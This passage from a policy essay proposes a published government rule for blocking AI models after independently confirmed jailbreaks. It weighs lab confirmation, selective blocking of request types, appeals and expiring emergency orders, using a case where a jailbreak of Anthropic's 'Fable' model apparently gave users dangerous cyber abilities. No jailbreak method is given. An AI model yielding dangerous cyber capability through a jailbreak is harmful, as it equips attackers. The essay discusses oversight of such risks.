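Suppose the government had published this rule in May: if two independent laboratories confirm that a jailbreak gives users a dangerous cyber ability that no other public model offers, the developer must block the affected kind of request within 24 hours. The laboratories could then have tested Anthropic's main defence, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Fable would have stayed available if they had agreed with Anthropic, and if they had found a new danger, customers would have lost only the affected kind of request. Such selective blocking seems feasible because Fable already passed some queries to an older model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland.

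A published rule would also have exposed a standard that was too strict. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry, since no company's safeguards resist all such jailbreaks. A government that had to write this rule down would likely notice the problem before applying the rule to one company. A published rule would also make it easier to test the suspicion of unequal treatment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* (2026) reports speculation that the government singled Anthropic out because of its earlier dispute with the Pentagon, and argues that public guidance on the threat and the remedy could end the speculation.

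The invented rule also has weaknesses. Because it compares each model with its rivals, it wouldn't be triggered if all of them became dangerous together. Competitors could abuse a trigger that anyone can set off with a report, which is why the rule needs the two laboratories. The rule wouldn't cover a danger nobody had foreseen, so the government would still want an emergency power. Hickok's point about adversaries also still applies, though it justifies hiding the test questions more than hiding the criteria or the procedure. Reviewers with security clearance could check the secret part.

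Nearly all the gain in accountability would come from publishing the criteria, giving reasons and allowing an appeal, rather than from making the action automatic. Automation did not make Robodebt accountable, and a decision about a single model leaves time for a person to read the laboratories' findings. A legal procedure for blocking unsafe models, which Anthropic accepts in principle, could include emergency orders that expire after, say, seven days unless the government publishes its reasons and an independent panel confirms the order. Under those terms, the order of 12 June would have expired on 19 June, 12 days before Fable 5 came back, unless both conditions had been met.
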